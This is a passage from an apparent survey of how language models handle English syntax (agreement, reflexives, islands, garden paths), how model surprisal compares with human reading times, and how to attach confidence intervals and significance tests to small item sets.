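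The models distinguished verbs that agreed with the subject from verbs that didn't. After a plural subject, the wrong verb had 5.6 bits more surprisal on average, which makes it about 50 times less likely than the right one. A distracting noun had a clear effect only when the subject was singular and the verb was wrongly plural. A plural distractor then lowered the verb's surprisal by 2.4 bits, making *were* about five times more likely in a string like *The key to the cabinets were* than in *The key to the cabinet were*. There was no evidence that the distractor mattered in grammatical sentences.

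This is compatible with the ordinary billion-parameter model failing about one agreement item in eight, since a model can show an average difference of several bits and still fail individual items. The suites are also stricter, because each item requires the right verb after both subjects. Two of the three suites also put the distractor in a relative clause, as in *The farmer that the clerks embarrassed knows many people*.

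Agreement was also the only group in the 2020 survey where the amount of training text clearly mattered, with models trained on only a million words doing badly. This and the 23-point improvement in the table suggest that learning agreement depends largely on seeing enough examples.

### Reflexive pronouns

A reflexive pronoun such as *herself* has to match a particular earlier noun, usually the subject of its own clause. In *The author that the senators liked hurt herself*, that noun is *author*.

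*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) reports that an early network preferred *himself* to *themselves* about 70% of the time in sentences like *the author injured himself*, but only about 10% of the time in sentences like *the author that the security guards like injured himself*. Guessing would give 50%, so in the second type the network was systematically matching the pronoun to something other than the subject.

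The other patterns suggest two causes. Accuracy was at least 75% when both nouns had the same number, but between 33% and 45% when the subject was plural and the nearer noun singular, as in *the authors that the security guard likes injured themselves*. The network therefore relied heavily on the nearer noun. It also had a general preference for *themselves*, which it chose almost every time after *the authors injured*. Both tendencies led to the wrong answer in the sentence with 10% accuracy.

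Hu and colleagues removed the second problem by comparing the probability of the same pronoun after different subjects. Models still did badly on the licensing suites, so a general preference for one pronoun can't fully explain their failures.

Models may also learn number agreement separately for each reflexive pronoun. In the maze experiment, Wilcox, Vani and Levy found that people did worse when the correct pronoun was singular, whether it was *himself* or *herself*. The models did worse only with *herself*, but by a much larger margin than people did. A speaker who knows the agreement rule should apply it to both pronouns, so the models' uneven results look more like knowledge of particular words, perhaps because *himself* is more common in their training text.

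Newer and much larger models can also have trouble with pronouns, which were the weakest topic for all five models in Liu and Reiter's study.

### *Any* and *ever*

Words such as *any* usually need a negative word in the right place, as in *No managers that respected the guard have had any luck*. Wilcox, Vani and Levy found that models fell behind on the suites that test this, while people did about as well on them as on the other suites.

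Negative words permit *any*, but so do questions (*Has the actor sold any?*), *if*, *only* and superlatives like *the fastest*. Linguists have long debated what these contexts have in common. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for a common mechanism inside several open models, mainly the one-billion-parameter Pythia.

Their method, activation patching, uses matched sentences in a new way. The researcher runs the model on one sentence and saves the output of a single component, then runs the model on the sentence's partner, replacing the same component's output with the saved one. If the prediction moves strongly toward what the model would predict for the first sentence, that component carries information about the difference between the two sentences.

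Kumon and Yanaka tested eight contexts that permit *any* or *ever* and found that the important components varied across contexts. They think this may be because the rule depends on meaning as well as sentence structure. If models learn each context separately, success after *no* is weak evidence of success after *if*, and the suites by Hu and colleagues test only *no*.

### Fillers and gaps

In *I know what our uncle grabbed in front of the guests*, *what* stands for the thing grabbed, and there is a gap after *grabbed* where that thing would normally appear. Linguists call *what* the filler and the whole pattern a filler-gap dependency. After *what*, a model should predict a gap and give a low probability to *the food* after *grabbed*. If *that* replaces *what*, the model should predict an object after *grabbed* and give a low probability to a continuation without one.

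The filler and the gap can be any number of clauses apart. In the hardest suite by Hu and colleagues, four verbs like *said* and *remarked*, each introducing another clause, separate *what* from its gap.

For these dependencies, Kumon and Yanaka did find a common mechanism. They tested seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts such as *It was the man that the boss scared*. The same few attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) were important in all seven. When they strengthened the output of three of these heads, scores rose on many of the SyntaxGym suites, including some that don't involve gaps. The heads may help the model track sentence structure in general.

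One suite did not improve, and Kumon and Yanaka argue that it is a bad test. It contains the ungrammatical sentence *You remember who the businessman showed the presentation to the visitors after lunch*. The success criterion requires *the businessman* to be more surprising after *who* than after *that*. But the sentence could still be grammatical at that point, because it could continue *showed the presentation to after lunch*.

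Wilcox, Vani and Levy had already acknowledged this problem. English speakers slow down at *the businessman* because they find it easier when *who* turns out to be the subject of the next verb. This expectation is weaker in models. A model that fails the suite therefore differs from human readers in this respect, but it may still have learned the rule.

### Islands

Some structures block a filler-gap dependency. *What did the guide say that the visitors photographed?* is a normal question, but *What did the guide leave because the visitors photographed?* is not. The *because* clause is an island, which is the linguistic term for a structure where a filler outside can't connect to a gap inside.

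To test for islands, researchers measure how much a filler reduces a model's surprisal at a gap. The reduction should be large in an ordinary clause but smaller or absent inside an island, where the filler can't be linked to the gap.

*What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (Wilcox, Levy and colleagues, 2018) tested two LSTMs on 24 items in which the island was a clause beginning with *whether*. In Google's large model, the filler helped significantly less inside the island than inside an ordinary clause, with or without *that*. The smaller model showed the same tendency, but the comparison with *that* clauses was not quite statistically significant.

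A year later, *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (Wilcox, Qian and colleagues, 2019) found no sign of this island in three other models. However, those models had trouble carrying the expectation of a gap into any embedded clause. If a filler hardly raises that expectation in an ordinary embedded clause, there is little effect for an island to block. Researchers therefore have to establish that a model handles ordinary embedded clauses before they can conclude much from its results on islands.

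A model could also appear to respect islands because it loses track of the filler when a sentence gets complicated. Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*, tested this by putting the gap after the island. In *I know what the guide who met the visitors photographed*, the gap comes after the relative clause, which is an island, so the sentence is grammatical. A model that had lost track of *what* would assign high surprisal to this gap. But in all three models they tested, the expectation of a gap returned after the relative clause. For Google's model, removing the filler added only about one bit of surprisal at a gap inside an island, but two to five bits at a gap beyond it. This control provides strong evidence that the models had not lost track of the filler.

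Islands also have exceptions. In *Which report did you file without reading?*, the phrase *without reading* is normally an island, but it can contain a gap because there is another after *file*. Linguists call the gap after *reading* a parasitic gap. In *What did the cook buy and the guest eat?*, the filler connects to a gap in each half, and filling only one of them would make the question ungrammatical. Linguists call this across-the-board movement.

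*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) cites studies in which pretrained language models captured various island effects but not these exceptions. Models trained on 10 to 100 million words, closer to the amount a child hears, failed to learn some of the basic islands, though the test was stricter.

A test of larger models gave better results on the exceptions. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) asked GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3 model to rate sentences in English and Norwegian. GPT-4 was right on all the English parasitic gaps, and on 83% of the across-the-board sentences in English but only 29% in Norwegian. The improvement in English could come from the larger models or from asking for ratings instead of comparing probabilities. The percentages also come from only 80 sets of sentences, divided among several constructions and two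 languages. Even so, the gap between the languages is wide enough to suggest that success in English doesn't guarantee success in other languages.

### Center embedding and garden paths

In center embedding, one clause sits in the middle of another, so the verbs come in the opposite order to their subjects, as in *The painting that the artist painted deteriorated*. The suites compare this sentence with *The painting that the artist deteriorated painted*, and the billion-parameter models chose the right order at least 94.7% of the time.

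That result is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would score 50% here, compared with roughly 25% in most other suites, and a program that matched the first verb to the nearest noun would also pass. Deeper embedding, as in the sentence about the trophy, is harder. In the retest by Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, it was the only topic on which the models scored clearly below perfect.

The garden-path suites also include *The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home*. Readers first take *kicked* as something the child did, until *found* shows that somebody kicked the child. The controls replace *kicked* with *forgotten*, which can't be misread this way, or add *who was* before the verb. The scoring rule is the same as for the ship sentence.

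In 2020, GPT-2-XL already scored close to the maximum on three garden-path test suites. When Hu and colleagues added phrases that lengthened the sentences without changing the grammar, its scores did not fall. The other models varied in how well they handled the longer sentences.

These scores show that a model's predictions change in the right way at *found*, but not that the model ends up with the right interpretation. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested interpretation with comprehension questions about garden-path sentences and easier controls. For the ship sentence, such a question might be whether the ship crossed the waters. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%, and the second best, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, 74%. Both did worse on the garden paths than on the controls, even though they could see the whole sentence before answering.

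### BERT and the word *not*

Ettinger's tests are mostly about meaning, and the results depend heavily on how they are scored. She tested two versions of BERT, a base model with 110 million parameters and a large one with 340 million. The expected word was the base model's first choice in eight (23.5%) of the 34 short texts like the one about lipstick, and the large model's first choice in 12 (35.3%). Both versions had the word among their top five choices in 18 texts.

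BERT's errors often made sense if one ignored the first sentence. In one text, Pablo wants to cut lumber to make shelves, so he asks his neighbor if he can borrow her ___. BERT's top suggestions were *car*, *house*, *room*, *truck* and *apartment*. A person might borrow any of these, but none would help him cut wood.

Some of the correct answers may also have required little understanding. Ettinger scrambled the words of the first sentence, and the large model still got 17.4% of the texts right on average. BERT often still answered correctly after such changes when the text contained a giveaway word such as *touchdown*, which suggests *football* whatever the word order.

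BERT looked better when Ettinger compared the expected word with the two wrong ones. The large model gave the expected word the highest probability of the three in 79.4% of the texts. This fell to 58.8% when she required a lead of at least 0.01. Even that requirement was generous, since the expected word led by about 0.74 on average in people's responses.

Results for the restaurant sentences were similar. The large model's top prediction matched the most common human answer only 13.6% of the time, but the model gave the verb a higher probability when the nouns were in the appropriate order 86.4% of the time. For example, *served* was its top prediction after both *which customer the waitress had* and *which waitress the customer had*, but the probability was 0.6 higher in the first case. BERT was therefore using the order of the nouns. Ettinger concludes that its errors came from lacking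 information about what customers and waitresses typically do, or from failing to work out what their roles imply.

In the negation tests, both versions always gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in simple sentences without *not*. For example, they ranked *bird* above *tree* after *A robin is a*. In sentences with *not*, they always gave the false ending the higher probability. The large model's top two predictions for *A robin is not a* were *robin* and *bird*.

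Yet BERT did well on some negated sentences. Eight of the negated sentences in Nieuwland and Kuperberg's set are things people might naturally say, such as *Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy*. The base model preferred the true ending in seven of these, and the large model in all eight. Neither model preferred the true ending in any of the eight less natural sentences, such as *Vitamins and proteins are not very bad*.

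Ettinger doubts that naturalness itself made the difference. She thinks BERT's training data probably contained more statements like the natural ones. She also suggests that training on prediction may be a poor way to learn what *not* means. Only a few words are likely after *A robin is a*, so a model that learns them will predict better. But almost any noun would make a true sentence after *A robin is not a*, so truth does little to narrow down the next word.

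## Do models have the same difficulties as human readers?

A model's surprisal usually rises at the words where people slow down, but not nearly enough to explain how much they slow down. Pass rates don't show this shortfall because they don't measure the size of an effect. Researchers can test for it using reading times from human experiments.

### From bits to milliseconds

Surprisal is in bits and reading time is in milliseconds, so the comparison needs an exchange rate. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, the rate should be the same everywhere. An extra bit should cost a reader the same extra time whether the word is rare or ends a garden path. Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen turned this idea into a test with four steps:

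1. People read the experimental sentences mixed with ordinary fillers.
2. The researcher computes a model's surprisal for the words in the fillers and fits a regression that predicts reading time from surprisal and from each word's length, frequency and position.
3. The researcher computes the model's surprisal in the critical region of the experimental sentences and uses the same regression to predict reading times there.
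4. The difference between the predicted times for the garden path and its control is the predicted slowdown, which the researcher compares with the slowdown in people.

The second step fits the regression to filler sentences. Fitting it to the garden-path sentences would make the test circular, because the regression would produce whatever rate best matched those sentences.

Because of spillover, the regression also needs rates for the words that follow. When Huang and colleagues fitted one for GPT-2, an extra bit of surprisal added 1.12 ms to the time on the word itself, 1.12 ms to the next word and 0.58 ms to the one after that. Suppose *remained* has 4 bits more surprisal in a garden path than in its control, and the next two words are equally predictable in both. The predicted slowdown over the three words is

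4 × (1.12 + 1.12 + 0.58) ≈ 11 ms.

*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) reports results for sentences like *The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm*. GPT-2's surprisal over the three critical words was on average four bits higher than over the same words in the control, and people took more than 300 ms longer to read them.

### The first comparisons

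Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) tested LSTMs on three kinds of garden-path sentence, including *The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid*. The models correctly predicted that people would slow down at *conducted*, but greatly underestimated by how much. They also seemed to get the order of difficulty of the three kinds wrong, but the two sets of human reading times came from only 73 and 224 people, too few to establish the order for human readers.

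In their maze experiment, Wilcox and colleagues also found that models systematically underpredicted how much ungrammatical sentences slowed people down. They ran four models on the same sixteen test suites that people had read. People and models favoured the grammatical version about equally often. The suites that gave people trouble also tended to give the models trouble, with a correlation of 0.71 between the human scores and GPT-2's. But the slowdowns predicted from surprisal differed from the human ones by an average of 95 ms for GPT-2 and 126 ms for Google's large LSTM.

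They took their exchange rate from the maze trials, including the critical words, instead of from separate fillers. This should have helped the models, since the rate partly reflected the slowdowns it had to predict. In a follow-up, they fitted the regression only to words outside the critical regions and used it to predict times for the critical words. The average error was larger in ungrammatical sentences (244 ms) than in grammatical ones (163 ms).

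The procedure assumes that reading time rises linearly with surprisal, which may not hold for the critical words because they are often far more surprising than ordinary ones. Wilcox and colleagues reply that earlier work with the maze task found a linear relationship even beyond 20 bits. In self-paced reading, there is some evidence that the slope flattens at high surprisal, but correcting for that would make the predictions even smaller. A slope that steepened would make them larger and closer to the human data, and Zhou and colleagues cite several studies that argue for this.

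Arehalli and colleagues tried giving syntax more weight. A word like *microbes* can have high surprisal just because it is rare, even when the sentence's structure is entirely predictable. They therefore trained LSTMs to also predict each word's supertag, a label for how the word combines with its neighbours. *Gathered* has one supertag in *The squirrels gathered near the tree* and another in *The squirrels gathered a few acorns*, where it takes an object. The surprisal of the supertag measures how unexpected the structure is. Adding this measure to ordinary surprisal raised the predicted slowdown at the critical word by less than 4 ms, and the predictions were still an order of magnitude too small.

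### Two thousand readers

Huang and colleagues collected enough data to determine the order of difficulty of the constructions. Their 2,000 participants provided 8,000 readings per condition and 220 to 440 per item. The same people read every construction, so differences between constructions could not come from differences between groups of readers.

Their Syntactic Ambiguity Processing Benchmark includes seven comparisons. Three use the matched garden paths with *fed*, *found* and *attacked*. A fourth uses 18 items with agreement errors. The other three reuse sentences from experiments by Adrian Staub and by Brian Dillon and colleagues. The table shows how much longer people spent on the word after the critical one, where most of the effects were largest.

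| Harder version, with the measured word in bold | Slowdown in people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained **relatively** calm | 202 ms | 179 to 224 ms |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained **relatively** calm | 150 ms | 117 to 184 ms |
| The girl found the lamb remained **relatively** calm | 64 ms | 34 to 92 ms |
| Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops **working** immediately | 57 ms | 45 to 70 ms |
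| Janet charmed the executive of the assistants who decides **almost** everything | 27 ms | 16 to 36 ms |
| Janet charmed the executives of the assistant who decides **almost** everything | No reliable effect | |
| The bus driver that the **kids** followed | No reliable effect | |

In the sentences about Janet, the ending of *decides* shows who makes the decisions. In the control, which has *the executive of the assistant*, either person could be the one who decides.

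People slowed down by 202 ms on the sentences with *fed*, but an LSTM trained on Wikipedia predicted a slowdown of 6.6 ms and GPT-2 predicted 7.1 ms. The human effect was about 10 times the predicted one for *found* (implying a prediction of roughly 6 ms), 7 times for agreement errors (8 ms) and 5 times for the executive who decides (5 ms). The models predicted about the same small slowdown in all four cases, while the human effects ranged from 27 to 202 ms.

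People found the *fed* sentences hardest, then the ones with *attacked*, then the ones with *found*. Neither model distinguished between the three. This is a more serious failure than underestimating the size of the slowdown, because rescaling the predictions can't fix it. Multiplying every prediction by 30 would make the predicted slowdown about right for the *fed* sentences but about three times too large for the *found* sentences.

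The benchmark is also large enough to compare individual items. The slowdown ranged from 59 to 258 ms among the *attacked* items, and only about two-thirds of the *found* items had a clear effect. These differences were mostly real. When Huang and colleagues split the participants into two groups, the groups largely agreed on which garden paths were hardest, with a reliability above 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. Surprisal explained at best about half of the variation that any measure could have explained. The plausibility of the misreading and the verb's usual grammar didn't fully explain it either, so nobody yet knows why some of these garden paths are so much harder than others.

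People generally read relative clauses like *The bus driver that the kids followed* more slowly than ones like *The bus driver that followed the kids*. Surprisal theory predicts the difficulty at *the kids*, where the less common structure becomes clear, but Huang and colleagues saw the slowdown at *followed*. Some theories predict a slowdown at the verb because the reader has to go back to *bus driver* and work out who followed whom. However, the evidence is ambiguous because difficulty with *the kids* could have spilled over onto *followed*.

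Both models in the study are old and small, but Huang and colleagues expect stronger ones to do no better, because models that predict text more accurately than GPT-2 have tended to match ordinary reading times less well. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *The Impact of Token Granularity on the Predictive Power*, tested whether the way models split words caused the problem. They trained models with eleven vocabularies, from 256 entries, which break most words into small pieces, to 128,000. Larger vocabularies generally increased the rise in surprisal at the critical word, but the predicted slowdowns were still far too small.

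### Is the theory wrong, or are the models?

One explanation for the shortfall is that surprisal is only part of what slows people down. When *remained* rules out the reading in which the girl feeds the lamb, readers may have to go back and reinterpret the sentence, a process psycholinguists call reanalysis. The other explanation is that surprisal theory is right but the models assign different probabilities to words than people do.

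Timkey and colleagues tested a version of the second explanation, that people may keep only one or two analyses of a sentence in mind while a language model can in effect keep many. A reader who has considered only the feeding analysis should be very surprised by *remained*, while a reader who has also kept the other analysis in mind should be less so.

To control the number of analyses, they trained 20 recurrent neural network grammars and varied how many parse trees each one kept, from 1 to 1,000. The predicted garden-path effects were largest with about 2 to 10 trees, when the model often dropped the correct tree before it was needed. With only one tree, the analyses were so poor that the critical word was surprising even in the control sentences.

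Timkey and colleagues then tested the extreme case by removing every tree with the correct analysis. The predicted slowdowns were still far below the human ones. The number of analyses can't be the main problem, because the models gave the critical word too much probability even when every remaining analysis ruled it out. Predictions for the filler sentences improved as the models kept more trees, so limiting the trees to suit garden-path sentences made predictions for ordinary reading worse.

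Two papers from earlier in 2026 offer more hope for surprisal theory. In *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026) studied a program that represents its uncertainty with a limited sample of analyses and resamples them as it processes a sentence. They showed mathematically that this method should enlarge garden-path effects. It should also make a wrong analysis harder to abandon the longer it lasts, because each resampling is another chance to lose the right one. People show this second pattern on the sentences about Babylon, but the networks that Futrell and colleagues tested did not. Timkey and colleagues, however, doubt that a different way of discarding analyses could close the gap between the sizes of the predicted and human effects, since discarding all the correct analyses did not.

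In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on garden-path sentences from Huang and colleagues' benchmark so that the reading times calculated from its surprisal came closer to human reading times. They tested it on held-out items that shared no ambiguous verbs or critical words with the training items.

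| Garden path | Share of the human slowdown before the extra training | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| *Fed* | 7% | 73% |
| *Found* | 19% | 83% |
| *Attacked* | 15% | 73% |

Training the smallest version of GPT-2 on the *fed* sentences alone raised the predicted slowdown at the word after the critical one from 9.6 to 51.5 ms for *found* sentences and from 18.1 to 48.9 ms for *attacked* sentences. The retrained model also got the order of difficulty right, and its surprisal matched human reading times on ordinary texts better than before, so it had learned something more general than the grammar of one construction.

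Yoshida and colleagues tested whether a neural network can learn to imitate any reading times. They used relative clauses like *The reporter that the senator attacked*, in which the difficulty at the verb probably comes from memory. After the extra training, the best model reproduced only 22% of the human effect, and most of the models became worse at predicting reading times on ordinary texts.

The result shows that a neural language model can produce slowdowns of nearly the right size from surprisal. It is weaker evidence about people, because the model was trained on human slowdowns. Readers would need to have acquired similar expectations in some other way, and nobody has shown how. Yoshida and colleagues also see a larger problem, which is that surprisal theory doesn't specify which probabilities count as a reader's expectations. If researchers can train a model however they like, it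 is hard to imagine a result that would prove the theory wrong. They suggest tightening the theory, for instance by allowing only models that learn from about as much ordinary text as a person encounters.

Research on how people read garden paths gives some support to reanalysis. Timkey and colleagues describe an earlier eye-tracking study, also led by Timkey, in which surprisal could account for the garden-path effect when the critical word did not send readers back to earlier words. But surprisal drastically underestimated how often that word did send them back, so much of the slowdown it fails to predict may come from rereading. Participants in standard self-paced reading can't reread, so they would have to rebuild the sentence from memory. In *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms*, Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026) similarly concluded that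 surprisal from language models is not enough to explain the effect. Their statistical model treats reading times as a mixture produced by several underlying processes, and they used data from four methods, including eye tracking and self-paced reading with and without the option of going back.

### Measuring changes in structure

Zhou and colleagues proposed replacing surprisal with their measure of changing beliefs about sentence structure. Before each word, their program assigns a probability q(t) to every possible tree *t* for the sentence. After the word, it assigns a new probability p(t). The size of the change is

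D = (1/(α − 1)) · log₂ Σ p(t) · (p(t)/q(t))^(α−1),

where the sum runs over all the trees and α is a positive number, other than 1, that the researcher chooses. A larger α gives more weight to the most likely trees. If the word changes nothing, D is zero. If the right tree had a probability of 1/8 before the word and becomes certain after it, D is 3 bits whatever the value of α.

Surprisal mixes this change with how unexpected the word is once the structure is known. After *The dog chased the*, the word *table* is much more surprising than *cat*, but either one leaves the sentence with the same structure. If garden paths are hard because the structure changes, the difference in surprisal between *table* and *cat* only adds noise to the measurement.

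The new measure correctly ranked the three garden paths by difficulty, with *found* easiest and *fed* hardest. Ordinary surprisal predicted about the same difficulty for *fed* as for *found*, and a measure based on supertags did not distinguish *fed* from *attacked*. The new measure still ranked them correctly when Zhou and colleagues estimated the exchange rate only from ordinary sentences, which is the stricter test. Its predicted slowdowns were larger than those from surprisal, especially with a high α, but smaller than people's.

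Zhou and colleagues' measure did not help explain why some items of one kind are harder than others. They point out that all the items of one kind go through nearly the same change of structure, so the measure has little to distinguish them by. The supertag measure generally did better.

Three constructions can be ranked in only six ways, so a measure has a one-in-six chance of getting the order right by chance alone. Zhou and colleagues mention that some other ways of drawing the trees and measuring the change often failed to match the human pattern, so part of their success may come from choosing a version that worked. A test on constructions that weren't used to choose the version would be more convincing, and Zhou and colleagues plan to try relative clauses and center embedding.

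### When people make the mistake

Human readers miss some errors when a distracting word is nearby. Psycholinguists use the term agreement attraction for the influence of *cabinets* on the verb in *The key to the cabinets were*. The misplaced *no* in *The bill that no senator likes has ever found any support* can create a linguistic illusion, in which people briefly accept an ungrammatical sentence.

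The transformers tested on sentences from Wagers and colleagues showed agreement attraction too. But the same distractors don't always mislead models and people equally, as Linzen and Leonard found with the sentences about the demo tape.

In the maze experiment by Wilcox and colleagues, people did worse than the models on some sentences and better on others. On sentences like *The lawyers that the mayor hired is very organized*, people read the correct verb faster than the wrong one no more often than chance. The models did worse with *ever* and *any*, going wrong when *no* was in the wrong place. On this evidence, this last illusion is stronger in the models than in people, though the maze task may weaken it in people by forcing them to read carefully.

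Attraction also affects comparisons between the sizes of the predicted and human slowdowns. The models generally predicted reading times more accurately on the suites for agreement, reflexives, *any* and *ever* than on the other suites. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that this is because nearby distractors reduce the human slowdown in these sentences. If so, the models came closer to the human times partly because people missed grammatical errors.

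Garden paths can mislead people even after they have finished reading. Huang and colleagues asked some participants *Did the girl feed the lamb?* after the sentence with *fed*, in which somebody feeds the girl. Participants answered such questions correctly only 44.1% of the time for the *fed* sentences and 37.2% for the *attacked* sentences, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that answered these questions perfectly would be a poor model of the participants, because it would understand the sentences better than they did.

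The right standard therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone asking whether a grammatical rule can be learned from text should use the grammar, and should count a preference for *were* after *The key to the cabinets* as a failure. Someone asking whether a model reads as people do should use the human data, and should expect the model to be affected by *cabinets*. A single set of probabilities can satisfy both, as these invented surprisals show:

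| | After *The key to the cabinet* | After *The key to the cabinets* |
|---|---|---|
| *was* | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| *were* | 8 bits | 5.6 bits |

The model passes the grammar test because *was* has lower surprisal than *were* both times. It also shows attraction, because the surprisal of *were* is 2.4 bits lower after *cabinets*. If that surprisal had stayed at 8 bits, the model would still have passed but shown no attraction. If it had fallen to 1 bit, the model would have failed.

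This qualifies Linzen's view that no single model can both avoid an error and make it. A model can always give the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one, and still give the wrong verb more probability in sentences that mislead people. But on questions that most people get wrong, such as those about the girl and the lamb, a model can't both match people's answers and be correct.

### What the missing milliseconds say about grammar

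A model that predicts too small a slowdown may still know as much grammar as people do. The largest human effects in the benchmark came from garden paths, which are grammatical. People slowed down by 202 ms after the garden path *The girl fed the lamb remained*, but by only 57 ms after the agreement error *the doctors stops*. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may dismiss the agreement error as a typo or a slip of their own memory, but have to repair a garden path to make sense of it. The size of a slowdown seems to depend more on the repair than on whether the sentence is grammatical.

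Timkey and colleagues estimate that each bit of GPT-2 surprisal adds roughly 2 ms to reading time in self-paced reading. At that rate, explaining a slowdown of 300 ms would take 150 extra bits, so the critical words would have to be about 10⁴⁵ times less likely in the garden path than in its control. No sensible model of English text would produce a ratio that extreme, because writers leave out commas and make mistakes far more often than it implies. Even a model with perfect knowledge of grammar would therefore underpredict the slowdown.

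The maze results are harder to dismiss. GPT-2's rate there was 12 ms per bit, so its average shortfall of 95 ms corresponds to about 8 bits. To close the gap, the model would have to make the ungrammatical words about 240 times less likely than it does now, a large but not absurd change. Most of the maze suites also compare grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, so the shortfall bears more directly on grammar. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that the models are less sensitive to broken rules than people are. That is a reasonable reading of their data, but the models prefer the grammatical version about as often as people do, and the conclusion depends on using the same number of milliseconds per bit for every kind of difficulty.

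A model's ability to match human slowdowns seems at least partly separate from its knowledge of grammar. Retraining GPT-2 raised its predicted slowdowns on garden-path sentences from a small fraction of the human effect to most of it, but its accuracy on the minimal pairs in BLiMP fell slightly, from 82% to 80%.

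## How much can twenty or thirty items show?

A set of 24 items can show that a model does much better than chance on a construction. It usually can't show which of two similar models is better, and a percentage score from it is far less precise than it looks. Yet experiments on people use sets of the same size and often get precise answers.

### Many readers, few sentences

The same person may take 300 ms to read a word one time and 500 ms the next, for reasons unrelated to grammar, so researchers average over many readings. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) measures how much this helps, using data from 1,020 people who decided whether strings of letters were English words. People answered about 16 ms faster when a similar string flashed up just before the word.

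Brysbaert and Stevens drew smaller samples from these data to estimate statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. With 20 words, the power was 17% for 20 participants and 99.8% for all 1,020.

The published figures show why. Even after allowing for differences between people and between words, single responses had a standard deviation of about 149 ms. Twenty people responding to 20 words give 200 responses in each condition, so the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its random error) is

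149 × √(1/200 + 1/200) ≈ 15 ms.

That is almost as large as the effect. With 1,020 people, it falls to about 2 ms. The effect also varied slightly between words, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 ms, but averaged over 20 words this adds an error of only 4.5/√20 ≈ 1 ms. Twenty words were enough because they all showed similar effects.

Adding participants does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few items. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, a 2014 paper by Westfall, Kenny and Judd, shows that as the number of participants grows, power typically approaches a ceiling below 100%, which depends on the sample of stimuli and can be low. This limit matters more for garden-path sentences than for single words. The benchmark by Huang and colleagues collected hundreds of readings per item and revealed large differences between garden-path sentences of the same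 kind, but it had only 24 items of each kind.

A given language model gives the same result for a sentence every time, so testing it again on the same items adds no information. The only variation left is between items, and only more items can reduce the error it causes.

Repeated runs can make a small set of items look large. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each, at a setting that removes nearly all randomness from a model's answers. The paper calculated that treating the 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, roughly the square root of 30.

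Repeating an item helps a little when a model's answers vary. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten judgments of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent judgments. Dentella and colleagues got 800 answers from each model by asking about 80 sentences ten times each, but the number of sentences is probably a better guide to the precision of the result than the number of answers.

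### What 18 out of 24 means

Suppose a model passes 18 of 24 items. If the items are a sample of all those someone could write to the same design, the model would pass some unknown share of the full range. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true share in about 95% of samples. For small sets, a good choice is the Wilson interval,

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

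where p̂ is the observed share, *n* is the number of items and *z* is 1.96.

| Items passed | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 68% to 100% |
| 18 of 24 | 75% | 55% to 88% |
| 24 of 24 | 100% | 86% to 100% |
| 750 of 1,000 | 75% | 72% to 78% |

Most introductory textbooks give a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 18 out of 24 it gives 58% to 92%, but for a perfect score it gives an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that the model would never fail. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this simpler approach, mainly with large tests in mind. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that the simpler approach understates the uncertainty. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple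 Bayesian interval did better, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

Whether an interval of 33 percentage points is too wide depends on the question. A model that guessed would pass between 25% and 33% of garden-path items, so one that passes 18 of 24 is clearly above chance. On center embedding, where guessing would score 50%, the same result is only just above chance.

Very large differences show up even in tiny sets. The larger BERT model preferred the true ending in all eight of Ettinger's natural sentences with *not* and in none of the eight less natural ones. The intervals are 68% to 100% and 0% to 32%, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

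### When is one model better than another?

Suppose model A passes 18 of 24 items and model B passes 14 of them. Comparing their separate intervals would waste information, because both models were tested on the same items. Items that both pass or both fail don't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, then on each item where they disagree, either model would be equally likely to be the one that passes.

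An exact version of McNemar's test compares two models using only the items on which they disagree. If the models are equally accurate, each of these items is equally likely to favour either one, so the probability that all *d* items favour the same model is 2 × (1/2)^d. This is 0.0625 for five items and 0.031 for six. The difference between the models can therefore be significant at the conventional 0.05 level only if they disagree on at least six items, and if they disagree on exactly six, all six must favour the same model.

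| Items on which the models disagree | Smallest significant split | Lead on a 24-item set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | None | |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 25 points |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 29 points |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 33 points |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 38 points |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 42 points |

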